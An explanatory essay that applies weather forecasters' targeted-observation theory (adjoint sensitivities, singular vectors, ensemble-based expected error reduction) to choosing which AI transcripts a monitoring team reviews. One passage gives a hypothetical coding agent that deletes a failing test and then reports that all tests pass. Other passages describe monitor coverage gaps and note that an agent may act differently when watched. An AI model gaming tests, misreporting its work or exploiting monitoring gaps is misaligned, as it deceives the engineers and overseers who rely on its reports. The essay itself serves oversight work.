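# Using targeted observation theory to allocate a limited AI monitoring budget

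## The problem of scarce observations in weather forecasting and AI monitoring

In targeted observation, weather forecasters take a small number of extra measurements where they expect these to improve one chosen forecast most. The American Meteorological Society also calls them adaptive observations, and the entry under that name in its *Glossary of Meteorology* defines them by their purpose, which is to improve a model's starting conditions for a selected weather feature or to optimise some measure of the forecast, such as its error.

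American aircraft have flown into hurricanes since 1947 to locate them and measure their strength. In 1982, government researchers began flying through the poorly measured air around tropical cyclones to improve computer forecasts, according to *Targeted Observations Project* by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. The idea of using the forecast model to decide where to send the aircraft is newer. Thorpe's *Predictability and Targeted Observations* dates its first discussion to a planning meeting of American meteorologists in October 1994. The first chance to try it in real time came over the North Atlantic in early 1997.

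Companies that run AI models now face a similar problem. Their systems produce more text and take more actions than people can examine. A small fraction may be harmful, so someone has to choose which part to examine closely. Meteorologists didn't design their theory for AI monitoring, and an AI agent, unlike a storm, might behave differently when observed. Any claim that the theory applies to AI monitoring is therefore an inference that needs its own support.

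### How forecasters make a numerical forecast

A weather model represents the atmosphere by the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at each point of a three-dimensional grid. Given all these values at one moment, the model uses the equations of fluid dynamics and thermodynamics to compute the values at the next moment, and repeats this to forecast several days ahead. The starting values are difficult to get because even a coarse grid with 100 points along each side has a million points, and no network of instruments measures them all.

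Forecasters therefore start from the previous forecast, which already gives a value for the present hour at every grid point. This is the *background*, the best estimate of the current state before any new observations come in. They then correct it with whatever observations balloons, surface stations, ships, airliners and satellites have reported, a procedure called *data assimilation*. Because the background and the measurements both have errors, the procedure gives less weight to whichever has the larger expected error.

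For a single number, and provided the two errors are independent, this comes down to a weighted average:

$$x_a = x_b + K\,(y - x_b), \qquad K = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_o^2}$$

Here $x_b$ is the background value, $y$ is the observation, and $x_a$ is the corrected value, which forecasters call the analysis. The typical errors of the background and the observation are $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_o$. Suppose the background temperature at some height over the Pacific is −40 °C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and an instrument with a typical error of 1 degree measures −43 °C. Then $K$ is 4/(4+1), or 0.8, and the analysis is −42.4 °C. The error variance, which is the square of the typical error, falls from 4 to 0.8.

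Where the background is already accurate to half a degree, $K$ is only 0.2, and the same instrument reduces the error variance from 0.25 to 0.20. The first measurement removed 64 times as much error variance as the second for the same instrument cost.

A real system makes this calculation for the whole grid at once. Errors at neighbouring points tend to be correlated, so one good measurement also corrects the values around it. The model then runs forward from the analysis, and a few hours later its output becomes the background for the next round, so new forecasts retain information from old observations.

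### Why errors grow, and why the oceans matter

The analysis is never exact, and because the atmosphere is chaotic, small errors in it can become large errors in the forecast. How fast an error grows depends on where it is. An error in the middle of a settled area of high pressure may have little effect for days, while one in the strong winds where a storm is forming can grow by drawing on the same energy as the storm. If it doubles every day, a wind error of 1 metre per second becomes 8 metres per second after three days.

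Thorpe calls the places where such growth begins *sensitive regions*. Their location changes with the weather, the length of the forecast, and the *verification region*, which is the place and time for which forecasters want to improve the forecast. A patch of air that matters a great deal to the forecast for Seattle on Saturday may hardly matter to the forecast for Los Angeles that day, or for Seattle on Friday.

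Weather observations are sparse over the oceans because most weather balloons are launched from land, and ships and airliners report only along their routes. In the middle latitudes weather mostly travels from west to east, so many of the storms that reach North America develop over the Pacific, where direct measurements are fewest. Satellites fill much of the gap, but unevenly. In the early 2000s, Thorpe warned that the next generation of satellite instruments would still resolve little inside and below cloud, which limits their use for observing storms. For the storm Lothar, which killed people in France and neighbouring countries in December 1999, most of the sensitive region lay within cloud layers. Satellite measurement has improved since Thorpe wrote, so the argument is weaker now, but it still applies.

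### The four steps, with one storm

In *The THORPEX Legacy*, Richardson, of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, divides targeting into four steps. THORPEX was a ten-year World Meteorological Organization research programme that ran many of the field trials. A hypothetical winter storm illustrates each step.

On a Sunday in January, forecasters run their model many times from slightly different starting states (an ensemble) and get conflicting results for the following Saturday. In some runs, a violent storm hits the coast of Washington and Oregon. In others, it turns north and weakens off Alaska. The forecasters choose this case because it has both high potential impact and large uncertainty, either of which would meet Richardson's test. They set the verification region as the Washington and Oregon coast on Saturday afternoon.

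The aircraft cannot fly until Wednesday, so forecasters must predict where a better measurement of that day's air would most improve Saturday's forecast for the coast. This sensitive area might be over a patch of ocean 1,500 kilometres north of Hawaii, around a disturbance that has not yet become a storm. Extra balloons from Seattle would be easier to arrange, but Wednesday's air over Seattle has little to do with Saturday's storm.

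To *select the observations*, the forecasters now look for instruments that can reach the patch. In the US winter storm programme, which Thorpe describes, aircraft flew from Hawaii and Alaska, and forecasters chose from flight tracks planned in advance. Richardson notes that in a 2003 Atlantic campaign, there was often nothing in the target area to redirect. In this case, a track from Hawaii passes through the right place, and the forecasters book it with twenty *dropsondes*, instrument packages that measure wind, temperature and humidity as they fall from the aircraft.

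On Wednesday the crew releases the dropsondes, and the readings go out at once to forecasting centres around the world. Forecasters do not always get the observations they request. In an eleven-month European trial in 2008, operators carried out 87% of the 1,402 balloon soundings that forecasters requested, but only 54% of the 226 soundings requested from ships.

The centres assimilate the readings and run the model again. Suppose the winds around the disturbance turn out to be stronger than in the background forecast. The correction at first changes the new forecast only over the mid-Pacific, then spreads eastward with the weather. Thorpe reports that in the winter of 2000, improvements from Pacific soundings covered many parts of the United States and Canada by 72 hours, which is Saturday in the imagined case. The new forecast for the coast may be better, no better, or worse, and the field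 campaigns produced cases of each kind.

The gap between Sunday and Wednesday is a practical weakness. Richardson gives two to three days as the usual delay between choosing a case and observing it. By then the uncertainty had often shrunk a good deal, so the aircraft's observations may have little left to resolve.

### What an AI deployment produces

A *deployment* is a setting where people use an AI model, such as a consumer chatbot or a coding agent inside a company. A chatbot produces mainly conversations, while an agent, a model that works through a task with software tools, produces a longer record.

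When an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails its tests, the task produces several kinds of records. They include the request, the replies and the tool calls, which are the commands the model issues to open a file, run a program or search the web. The surrounding software keeps an action log of what those commands did. Many models also generate written reasoning, the intermediate steps they work through before they act. Everything a person could read from one task makes up a transcript, or trajectory. The neural network also computes numbers called internal activations as it processes each token (a word or piece of a word), but few people could make sense of these by looking at them.

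These records can contain different information. If the agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program, the action log contains the deletion, but the agent's closing message may tell the engineer only that all tests now pass.

A *monitor* is an automated system that scores such records for signs of harm or misbehaviour. It is often a second AI model with instructions about what to look for. In the experiments in Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers*, for instance, the monitor scores an agent's trajectory from 1 to 10. A *probe* is a small classifier that works on the monitored model's activations instead of its text. It adds very little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway. In a *review*, a person or an expensive model examines one interaction closely.

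Companies combine these tools. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes an arrangement in which monitors flag suspicious activity in transcripts, and human reviewers judge the flagged activity and decide how to respond. This process is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted, so it can reveal harm but cannot block it.

### Why close review cannot cover everything

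Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that the company was processing more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, about seven times as many as a year earlier. Its internal AI tools for developers alone processed more than 3 trillion tokens a day, up from half a trillion in March.

A person who reads 250 words a minute can read roughly 160,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, at three quarters of a word per token. Reading those 3 trillion tokens from one company's developer tools in a day would take about 19 million people. The total includes many repeats, because agents process the same files and instructions again and again. But even if 99% of the tokens were repeats, reading the rest would take almost 190,000 people working full time.

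Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a risk report covering February to July 2026. According to a second-hand account, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's offline monitors scored all of the extended reasoning from its common internal agent setups, 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. After a further filter, about 50 trajectories a week reached human researchers. Coverage may be wider now, since Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

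Sampling works well for some questions. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* analyzes how people's habits change over time, using 0.1% of users in a selected group of accounts. At that rate, a billion accounts would yield a sample of a million, which is enough to measure anything common. But if 100 of the billion accounts were engaged in some dangerous misuse, the sample would probably contain none of them.

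The *inclusion probability* of an interaction is the known chance that the selection procedure picks it for review. If 0.2% of interactions are sampled at random, each has a one in 500 chance of being picked, so a reviewer who finds three harmful cases in the sample can estimate that there are about 1,500 in total, with a wide margin of error. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that a monitor or review scheme catches.

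### Two budgets and one question

A company may have enough computing power to run cheap automated scoring on all its traffic. Close review draws on a separate budget of expert hours or runs of an expensive model, and that budget stays small.

An incident at Anthropic shows the two at work. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrongly applied setting switched off the biological-weapons filters on traffic from the company's feedback contractors, along with the logging of anything the filters would have caught. Anthropic had to review about 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that the company ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn, and that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those. Once the company set aside deliberate safety testing, ai.rud.is reports,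 62 transcripts remained, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The automated pass left few enough transcripts to read in an afternoon or so, but any harmful transcript that the model scored as harmless would never have reached the second stage.

Losses at successive stages multiply. Suppose a monitor covers 25% of traffic and flags 80% of the harmful cases within it, and a filter then passes half of those on to reviewers. If harmful cases are spread evenly over the traffic, overall recall is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%, far below the monitor's own 80%. GovAI similarly objects that Anthropic currently discloses how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions, but not how many of these pass the later filters and reach a person. GovAI also asks companies to publish the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type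 of deployment.

The allocation problem concerns the second budget: given a fixed number of reviews, where does the next one teach most?

The most instructive review is the one expected to reduce uncertainty the most about a quantity chosen beforehand, such as the share of a coding agent's sessions in which it tampers with tests. By this measure, a review with a predictable result has almost no value, however alarming the transcript, though the team may still need to do it to stop the harm. A monitoring team has to choose its quantity before it can decide what to review, just as the forecasters had to choose a coast and an afternoon before they could decide where to send the aircraft.

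## Sensitivity: where a small initial error does most damage to a forecast

To find the patch of ocean where an aircraft's measurements would help most, forecasters need to know how an error at each point in the initial state would affect the forecast. They first reduce the forecast to a single number $J$, such as the average wind speed along the Washington and Oregon coast on Saturday afternoon. *Sensitivity* is how much a small error in the initial state changes $J$. Mathematically, it is the gradient of $J$ with respect to the initial state, with one entry for every variable at every grid point. If the entry for the wind at some point over the Pacific is 3, an error of 0.1 metres per second there changes $J$ by about 0.3.

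Forecasters could estimate each entry of the gradient by changing one initial value slightly and rerunning the model, but a model with a million initial values would need a million extra runs. An *adjoint model* produces the whole gradient in a single run backwards in time.

### How an adjoint model works

Small errors behave more simply than the weather itself. Over a short enough forecast, doubling the initial error roughly doubles the final one, so a matrix can describe how errors develop around a given forecast:

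$$\delta x_t = M\,\delta x_0$$

Here $\delta x_0$ is the initial error and $\delta x_t$ is the error at time $t$. Meteorologists call $M$ the tangent-linear model. Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, define the adjoint model as its transpose, $M^T$. By the chain rule, multiplying by the transpose turns the gradient at the end of the forecast into the gradient at the start:

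$$\nabla_{x_0} J = M^T\,\nabla_{x_t} J$$

Take a toy atmosphere with two variables, the wind at the coast and the wind over a patch of the Pacific. Suppose that errors in them develop over two days as follows, with the first day's matrix on the right:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 3\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

On the first day, an error in the Pacific wind adds twice its size to the error at the coast. On the second day, it adds an amount equal to its size, and then shrinks by half.

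The forecast quantity is the coastal wind at the end of the second day, so the backward run starts from (1, 0). Multiplying by the transpose of the second day's matrix gives (1, 1), so one day before the verification time, errors of the same size in either place affect the forecast equally. Multiplying by the transpose of the first day's matrix gives (1, 3), so two days before the verification time, an error over the Pacific changes the coastal forecast three times as much as an error of the same size at the coast.

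A real adjoint repeats this multiplication for every time step of the forecast. The matrix for each step depends on the weather at that moment, so forecasters first run the ordinary model forwards and save the weather it predicts at each step.

### Singular vectors: the errors that grow fastest

The gradient belongs to one forecast quantity. Forecasters may instead want to know which initial error, among all errors of a given size, grows into the largest overall error in the verification region. The answer is the leading *singular vector*, and its growth factor is the singular value. Winkler and Denhard (2025), in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*, derive it from the ratio of the final error to the initial one:

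$$\frac{\lVert M\,\delta x_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \delta x_0\rVert^2} = \frac{\delta x_0^T\,M^T M\,\delta x_0}{\delta x_0^T\,\delta x_0}$$

The ratio is largest when $\delta x_0$ is the eigenvector of $M^T M$ with the largest eigenvalue. In the toy atmosphere that eigenvalue is about 10.23, and its square root, the leading singular value, is about 3.20. The eigenvector is about (0.31, 0.95), which is mostly Pacific wind. An error of length 1 in this direction becomes (3.16, 0.48) after two days. An error of length 1 at right angles to it (0.95, −0.31) shrinks to length 0.16, because its effects on the coastal wind almost cancel.

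The singular vector is very close to the gradient here because nearly all the error growth ends up in the coastal wind. The two can differ more in a full weather model, where a verification region contains thousands of values that can be wrong in different combinations.

For a full model, $M$ would have a million rows and a million columns, so no one writes it out. The usual algorithm instead runs the tangent-linear and adjoint models repeatedly to extract only the leading singular vectors. For ten cases from a 1998 Pacific field campaign, Cardinali and Buizza (2003), in *Forecast skill of targeted observations*, found that the ten leading singular vectors accounted for 44% of the two-day forecast error on average. The next ten added only 3%, so more than half of the error lay outside all twenty.

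### Sensitive places and uncertain places

A flight is justified only where the forecast is sensitive to errors and the current weather is poorly known. The wind just upstream of a city may be critical to its forecast but already well known, because balloons measured it an hour ago. An error in the wind over the far South Pacific cannot reach Seattle within two days, even if that wind is poorly known.

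If the initial errors are independent, each adds its squared sensitivity times its variance to the variance of the forecast quantity. Suppose another aircraft has already flown through the toy atmosphere's Pacific patch, leaving a typical error of 0.5 metres per second there, compared with 2 at the coast. The Pacific wind then contributes $3^2 \times 0.5^2 = 2.25$ to the forecast variance, and the coastal wind contributes $1^2 \times 2^2 = 4$. The coast is now the larger source of error, even though the forecast is only a third as sensitive to it. The weight that data assimilation gives to the instrument also affects how much of either contribution a new measurement would remove.

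Whether singular vectors take this into account depends on how forecasters measure the size of the initial error. *Total-energy singular vectors* use physical energy, which is the sum of the squared errors in wind, temperature and surface pressure, with fixed weights. By this measure, a wind error of 1 metre per second over Kansas is the same size as one over the mid-Pacific, although the error is much less likely over Kansas because it has weather balloons.

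*Hessian singular vectors* replace energy with a measure of how likely the error is:

$$\lVert \delta x_0\rVert^2 = \delta x_0^T\,A^{-1}\,\delta x_0$$

The matrix $A$ contains the expected variances of the errors in the analysis and the correlations between them. A given wind error counts as larger where the wind is better known, so the search favours errors that the analysis could plausibly contain. The name refers to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost function that data assimilation minimises to find the analysis. The Hessian gives an estimate of $A^{-1}$.

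With the errors of 2 and 0.5 given above, the leading Hessian singular vector in the toy atmosphere is about (0.98, 0.19), while the total-energy version remains (0.31, 0.95). A forecaster using the Hessian vector would send the aircraft to the coast, while one using the total-energy vector would send it back over the Pacific patch that another crew had just measured. Only the Hessian version uses what is already known about the initial errors, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the estimate of $A$.

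### A test on two storms of December 1999

Researchers in a real campaign cannot rerun the same weather with the aircraft somewhere else. *Potential improvement of forecasts of two severe storms using targeted observations* (Leutbecher, Barkmeijer and colleagues, 2002) avoids this problem by using simulated measurements. It was the first study to use Hessian singular vectors for targeting, and it examines two storms that several operational models had forecast badly one to three days ahead. One crossed Denmark on 3 December 1999 with gusts above 50 metres per second, and the other, Lothar, struck France on 26 December.

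For each storm, the researchers ran the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from four weather services' analyses of the same moment. They treated the best of the four forecasts as the truth and a poor one as the control, the forecast to correct. For Lothar, the storm's central pressure after two days was 968 hectopascals in the truth run and 983 in the control, a much weaker storm. They then took wind and temperature profiles from the truth run at chosen places, as if balloons or dropsondes had measured them, and assimilated these into the control's initial state. Both runs used the same model, so any difference between them came from the initial state.

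The researchers had 40 soundings to place. They ranked locations by the energy of the five leading singular vectors, once using total-energy vectors and once using Hessian ones, and each time spread the soundings 280 kilometres apart over the highest-ranked 3.1 million square kilometres. For comparison, they made five random draws of 40 sites from 219 spread over the North Atlantic and the polar region. They also searched for the best possible zone by testing 14 or 15 rectangles of the same area and choosing the one that gave the smallest forecast error. A forecaster could not do this in real time because it requires knowing the true state of the atmosphere.

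For Lothar, the Hessian target shared 23 of its 40 sites with the best zone, while the total-energy target shared only 7. Part of the total-energy target lay over North America, where routine observations already keep errors small. The Hessian target produced a smaller forecast error than all but the best of the 14 rectangles, while four rectangles beat the total-energy target. One of the five random placements nearly matched the Hessian target, and three of the five produced clearly better forecasts than the total-energy target, judging by maps of sea-level pressure.

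The Danish storm gave a more awkward result. The table shows the error remaining after two days as a percentage of the control's error. The verification region is four times as large as the area around the storm.

| Placement of the 40 soundings | Whole verification region | Area around the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Best zone | 61 | 43 |
| Total-energy target | 81 | 71 |
| Hessian target | 84 | 67 |
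| Random (five draws) | 70, 74, 88, 79, 75 | 83, 80, 105, 74, 65 |

Around the storm, only one of the five random draws of soundings beat the targets, and another made the forecast worse than having no extra soundings. Over the whole region, four of the five beat both targets. Leutbecher and colleagues explain that random soundings sample a larger area and so correct large-scale errors unrelated to the storm. That is reasonable, and the storm was what mattered to people in Denmark. But the team had computed the singular vectors to reduce error over the whole region, and by that measure random placement did better in this case.

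Random placement did so well partly because 40 soundings are quite a lot. Leutbecher and colleagues estimate that five to ten of them would fall in the sensitive region by chance, and they expect random placement to do considerably worse with fewer soundings. Two storms are too few for a firm conclusion, and ECMWF later compared targeted with random areas on a much larger scale.

### How large an area, and how accurate an instrument

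Leutbecher and colleagues also varied the size of the target area. Ten soundings within 0.9 million square kilometres improved the forecast of Lothar somewhat but hardly improved that of the Danish storm. Both forecasts improved clearly only when the target covered about 3 million square kilometres, an area a little smaller than India.

To estimate the largest possible improvement, the team simulated 3,393 soundings covering the whole northern hemisphere. Ten widely spaced soundings in the 3-million-square-kilometre Hessian target removed about 70% of the error in Lothar's central pressure that the full network could remove, and about half for the Danish storm. Measured by total error over the verification region, the same ten removed only 28% for Lothar and 37% for the Danish storm. The number of soundings forecasters need therefore depends on which quantity they want to predict accurately.

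All these simulated measurements were free of errors. For Lothar, the team repeated nine of the placements five times each, adding realistic random instrument errors. In 44% of these runs, the noisy measurements produced a better forecast than the error-free ones.

Instrument noise can improve a forecast half the time even though it does slight harm on average. Suppose the forecast is still 10 units too high after assimilation because the soundings corrected only part of the initial error. If noise then shifts it by 1 unit, up or down with equal probability, the error becomes 11 or 9, and the squared error averages 101 instead of 100. As the noise grows relative to the remaining error, it improves the forecast less than half the time. A single better or worse forecast after a flight is therefore weak evidence about whether the aircraft went to the right place.

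The simulations probably overstate what targeting can achieve. They assume a perfect model, so initial errors are the only ones to correct, and the team chose two forecasts that had failed. In an ordinary week, the control forecast may already be close to the truth. A measurement in a sensitive area can then make the forecast worse, because the atmosphere amplifies the instrument's error too.

### Where the linear theory stops working

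The matrix $M$ describes how small errors develop over short periods. A wind error of 0.1 metres per second may grow as $M$ predicts, but an error of 5 metres per second might send the storm along a different track, where $M$ no longer applies. Leutbecher and colleagues cite evidence that this limit may matter after only one day for initial errors of typical size, although most targeting looks about two days ahead. Winkler and Denhard recommend splitting long forecasts into shorter pieces for the same reason.

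The tangent-linear model may also omit important physics. The version used for the two storms had no moist processes, yet other research suggests that heat released by condensing water was central to Lothar's early development. Leutbecher and colleagues therefore leave open whether the Hessian vectors gave the right zone for the wrong reasons.

$M$ describes errors around one forecast path, and in a real campaign that forecast is already a day or two old when the aircraft takes off. The two-storm study suggests that the choice of path may have little effect on which sites are selected. Recomputing the singular vectors along the truth run instead of the control moved no more than 5 of the 40 sites, while switching from total-energy to Hessian vectors moved 26 of the 40 for Lothar. However, both paths started from analyses of the same moment, so the test did not include the extra error of an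 old forecast.

Researchers can avoid the linear assumption by using the full model to search for the most damaging initial error. In *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026), the search starts from a random error within a size limit, runs the forecast with and without it, and measures the difference. It then uses the gradient to adjust the error so that the difference grows, and repeats. Each repetition needs a new gradient, which in a physical model means running an adjoint that takes a great deal of work to write and maintain. The study uses FuXi, an AI weather model whose gradients take almost no extra work to obtain.

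### Gradients from AI weather models

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere some hours ahead. During training, backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute how the forecast error depends on each weight. Researchers can hold the weights fixed and continue the same computation back to the input to get the gradient of the error with respect to the initial state. *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is equivalent to running an adjoint model.

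*Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) reports that computing sensitivities takes minutes or hours on a graphics processor, rather than days or weeks on a supercomputer. Memory remains a constraint. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a coarse, 1-degree version of Google DeepMind's GraphCast because gradients through longer forecasts take up more memory.

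Early comparisons disagree on whether these gradients match the atmosphere's own. Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, studied Xynthia, a cyclone that struck western Europe in February 2010. They computed how the kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay depended on the state of the atmosphere 36 hours earlier, and found patterns very similar to those from a physical adjoint. According to Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the main driver in both was the same narrow filament of moisture, though the AI model's patterns were smoother. ECMWF's GraphDOP, which learns directly from observations, also gave sensible results for a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022. Laloyaux and colleagues had no physical adjoint to compare with, but when they lengthened the forecast from one day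 to three, the most influential satellite measurements moved west, towards where the weather was coming from.

Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast's six-hour response to wind changes in the jet stream with that of a physical adjoint and found serious discrepancies. The software computed the gradients correctly to 15 digits, but parts of them made no physical sense. The physical adjoint showed temperature sensitivity upstream, as it should when weather travels with the wind. GraphCast's temperature sensitivity was entirely at the starting point, and its humidity sensitivities were ten times as strong as the physical ones. NeuralGCM, a hybrid that combines physical equations with neural networks, showed upstream patterns, but with noise at various heights. The physical adjoint left out convection and other small-scale processes, which may explain some of the disagreement over humidity.

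A fairer test needs an AI model and an adjoint that describe exactly the same system. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, built such a test by simulating a layer of fluid heated from below. They trained four neural networks on the same 50 simulations and compared their gradients with the exact adjoint on 20 new simulations. All four forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps, but their gradients varied far more. In the table, a pattern match of 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. A gradient error of 1 equals the error of a map of zeros.

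| Network, from best to worst forecasts | Pattern match with the adjoint | Gradient error |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.3 | 2 |
| AFNO | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| FNO | 0.3 | 2 |

The Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its gradients were no better than those of the worst forecaster. By the error measure, three of the four networks produced sensitivity maps that were less accurate than a map of all zeros. The networks are trained to predict the next state, which only indirectly constrains how they respond to small changes.

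Higgs and colleagues found a related problem in the three-variable system that Edward Lorenz used to demonstrate chaos in 1963. Their network's forecasts were almost perfect overall, but its gradients were least accurate in the stable parts of the system, where it forecast best. Errors hardly grow there, so a network can have the wrong sensitivities and still predict well. The gradients were more accurate near the unstable centre, where small errors decide which way the system goes. This is mildly encouraging for targeted observation, which focuses on unstable places, but Lorenz's system is far simpler than the atmosphere.

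Evidence also suggests that AI weather models get the growth of very small errors wrong. Winkler and Denhard found growing error patterns in Huawei's Pangu-Weather using only forward runs, without gradients. But they cite work by Selz and Craig in which errors in the same model grew at a rate that did not depend on their initial size, while a physical model strongly amplified the smallest errors.

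The Center for Western Weather and Water Extremes (CW3E, 2025), where several of the Xynthia researchers work, expects gradients like these to help plan reconnaissance flights over the Pacific. The easiest way to check a gradient before relying on it is to change the initial state slightly, rerun the AI model and see whether the forecast changes as the gradient predicts. All four of Chen and colleagues' networks passed this check, including those whose gradients looked nothing like the real fluid's. The check doesn't show whether a network responds as the atmosphere would, so forecasters also need to compare the network with a physical model or actual measurements.

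## Expected error reduction: choosing an observation before it is taken

Before an aircraft takes off, forecasters planning the flight need to know how much each possible measurement would improve the forecast. The *expected error reduction* is how much an observation is expected to lower the forecast's error variance. Berliner, Lu and Snyder (1999), in *Statistical design for adaptive weather observations*, treat choosing observations as a problem of statistical design. The expected reduction depends on how uncertain the current state is, how errors grow, what the instrument measures and how well, and how the assimilation system uses the reading.

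### One measurement and one forecast quantity

A forecast quantity $J$, such as the coastal wind, has sensitivity $g$, the gradient from the previous section. The background errors have a covariance matrix $P$, whose diagonal entries are the error variances at each point and whose other entries show how strongly the errors at two points vary together. If the background is wrong by $e$, the forecast of $J$ is wrong by $g^Te$, and the variance of that error is $g^TPg$.

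The vector $h$ describes what the instrument measures. It has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere for a wind sensor at one grid point, and several non-zero entries for a satellite reading that averages several layers of air. The instrument's error variance is $r$.

When the reading arrives, forecasters subtract the value that the background predicts for it. The difference combines the background's error, $h^Te$, with the instrument's, so its variance is $h^TPh + r$. Its covariance with the forecast error is $g^TPh$. The rest is ordinary regression. Using one variable to predict another removes variance equal to their squared covariance divided by the variance of the predictor:

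$$\text{expected error reduction} = \frac{(g^TPh)^2}{h^TPh + r}$$

The numerator measures how closely the measured quantity is tied to the forecast. The product $Ph$ describes how errors in the measured quantity vary with errors elsewhere, and $g$ weights each of those errors by its effect on the forecast. If the numerator is zero, the measurement is not expected to reduce the forecast's error, however uncertain the measured quantity is. The instrument's error appears only in the denominator, so a noisier instrument always gives a smaller expected reduction.

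The formula does not include the reading itself, so forecasters can score any number of measurements before taking them. Hamill and Snyder, in *Using Improved Background Error Covariances from an Ensemble Kalman Filter for Targeted*, do this with a version of the formula for the total error of the analysis. Their program calculates how much an observation at each possible site would reduce that error, then picks the site with the largest reduction.

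In the toy atmosphere of the previous section, $g$ is (1, 3), for the wind at the coast and the wind over a patch of the Pacific. Suppose the background errors are uncorrelated, with variance 4 at the coast and 1 over the Pacific, and the instrument has $r = 1$. The forecast variance is then $1^2 \times 4 + 3^2 \times 1 = 13$. Measuring the coastal wind removes $4^2/(4+1) = 3.2$ of this, and measuring the Pacific wind removes $3^2/(1+1) = 4.5$. The Pacific is the better target, even though forecasters already know its wind more accurately.

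Now suppose a better instrument, with an error variance of 0.25, has already measured the Pacific wind and cut its variance from 1 to 0.2. Another measurement there with the ordinary instrument removes only $(3 \times 0.2)^2/(0.2+1) = 0.3$. A measurement at the coast would still remove 3.2, so the aircraft should go there.

Correlation between the two background errors can also change the choice. If it is 0.5, a reading at the coast corrects the estimate of the unmeasured Pacific wind as well, which has three times the effect on the forecast. This makes the coast the better target again.

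| Background errors | Forecast variance | Removed by measuring the coast | Removed by measuring the Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 13 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Uncorrelated, Pacific already measured | 5.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 19 | 9.8 | 8.0 |

The US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) call this quantity *signal variance*. NCEP's *Introduction to signal variance* defines a signal as the difference between two analyses or forecasts, one with the targeted observations and one without. The average squared size of this difference equals the expected error reduction if $P$ and $r$ are correct. If they are wrong, an observation can change the forecast a lot without improving it.

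### How forecasters rank flight tracks

For a real model, $P$ is as large as the matrix $M$ of the previous section, and nobody knows its true entries. *Adaptive sampling with the ensemble transform Kalman filter Part I* (Bishop, Etherton and Majumdar, 2001) introduced a fast way to approximate $P$. A Kalman filter is a data assimilation method that tracks the expected errors as well as the state. The *ensemble transform Kalman filter* estimates those errors from a few dozen forecasts.

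Forecasting centres already run ensembles, so the method needs no extra forecasts. It treats each forecast's difference from the ensemble average as a sample of the background error. Majumdar, Bishop and colleagues (2002), in *A Comparison of ETKF Targeting Guidance with ECMWF and NRL TE-SVs Targeting Guidance*, used 25 such differences from ECMWF forecasts that started 36 hours before the planned observations. In their experience, 50 gave very similar maps. The US winter storm flights of that time added 20 NCEP forecasts. Hamill, Yang and colleagues (2013) report in *Impact of Targeted Winter Storm Reconnaissance Dropwindsonde Data on Mid-latitude Numerical Weather* that by 2011 the flights used ensembles from American, European and Canadian centres.

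An ensemble also removes the need for an adjoint model. The term $g^TPh$ is the covariance between the measured quantity and the forecast quantity, and forecasters can calculate it directly from the ensemble. Suppose five forecasts give Wednesday's wind over the patch of ocean as 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28 metres per second, and the same five give Saturday's coastal wind as 15, 21, 20, 29 and 30. The ocean wind has a variance of 10, the coastal wind has a variance of 40.5, and their covariance is 19. Measuring the ocean wind with a dropsonde whose error variance is 1 has an expected reduction in the coastal wind's variance of $19^2/(10+1)$, or about 33 of the 40.5.

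Before scoring a flight, forecasters account for the routine observations that balloons, satellites and airliners will make at the same hour. They rescale and recombine the ensemble differences so that the spread matches the error they expect to remain after those observations. Without this step, the flight's score would include error that the routine network would remove anyway. In the toy atmosphere, forecasters would send the aircraft to the Pacific expecting a reduction of 4.5 when only 0.3 is available.

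A flight releases many dropsondes, so the formula becomes a matrix expression:

$$S = M P H^T (H P H^T + R)^{-1} H P M^T$$

$P$ describes the errors left after the routine observations, $H$ has one row for each measurement on the flight, and $R$ contains the instrument errors. $M$ carries errors forward to the verification time. Forecasters don't have to compute $M$, because the ensemble forecasts already extend to Saturday and their differences on that day give the same information. The flight's score is the sum of the diagonal entries of $S$ within the verification region. The term $HPH^T$ includes the correlations between neighbouring dropsondes, so releasing twenty of them into the same air gains little.

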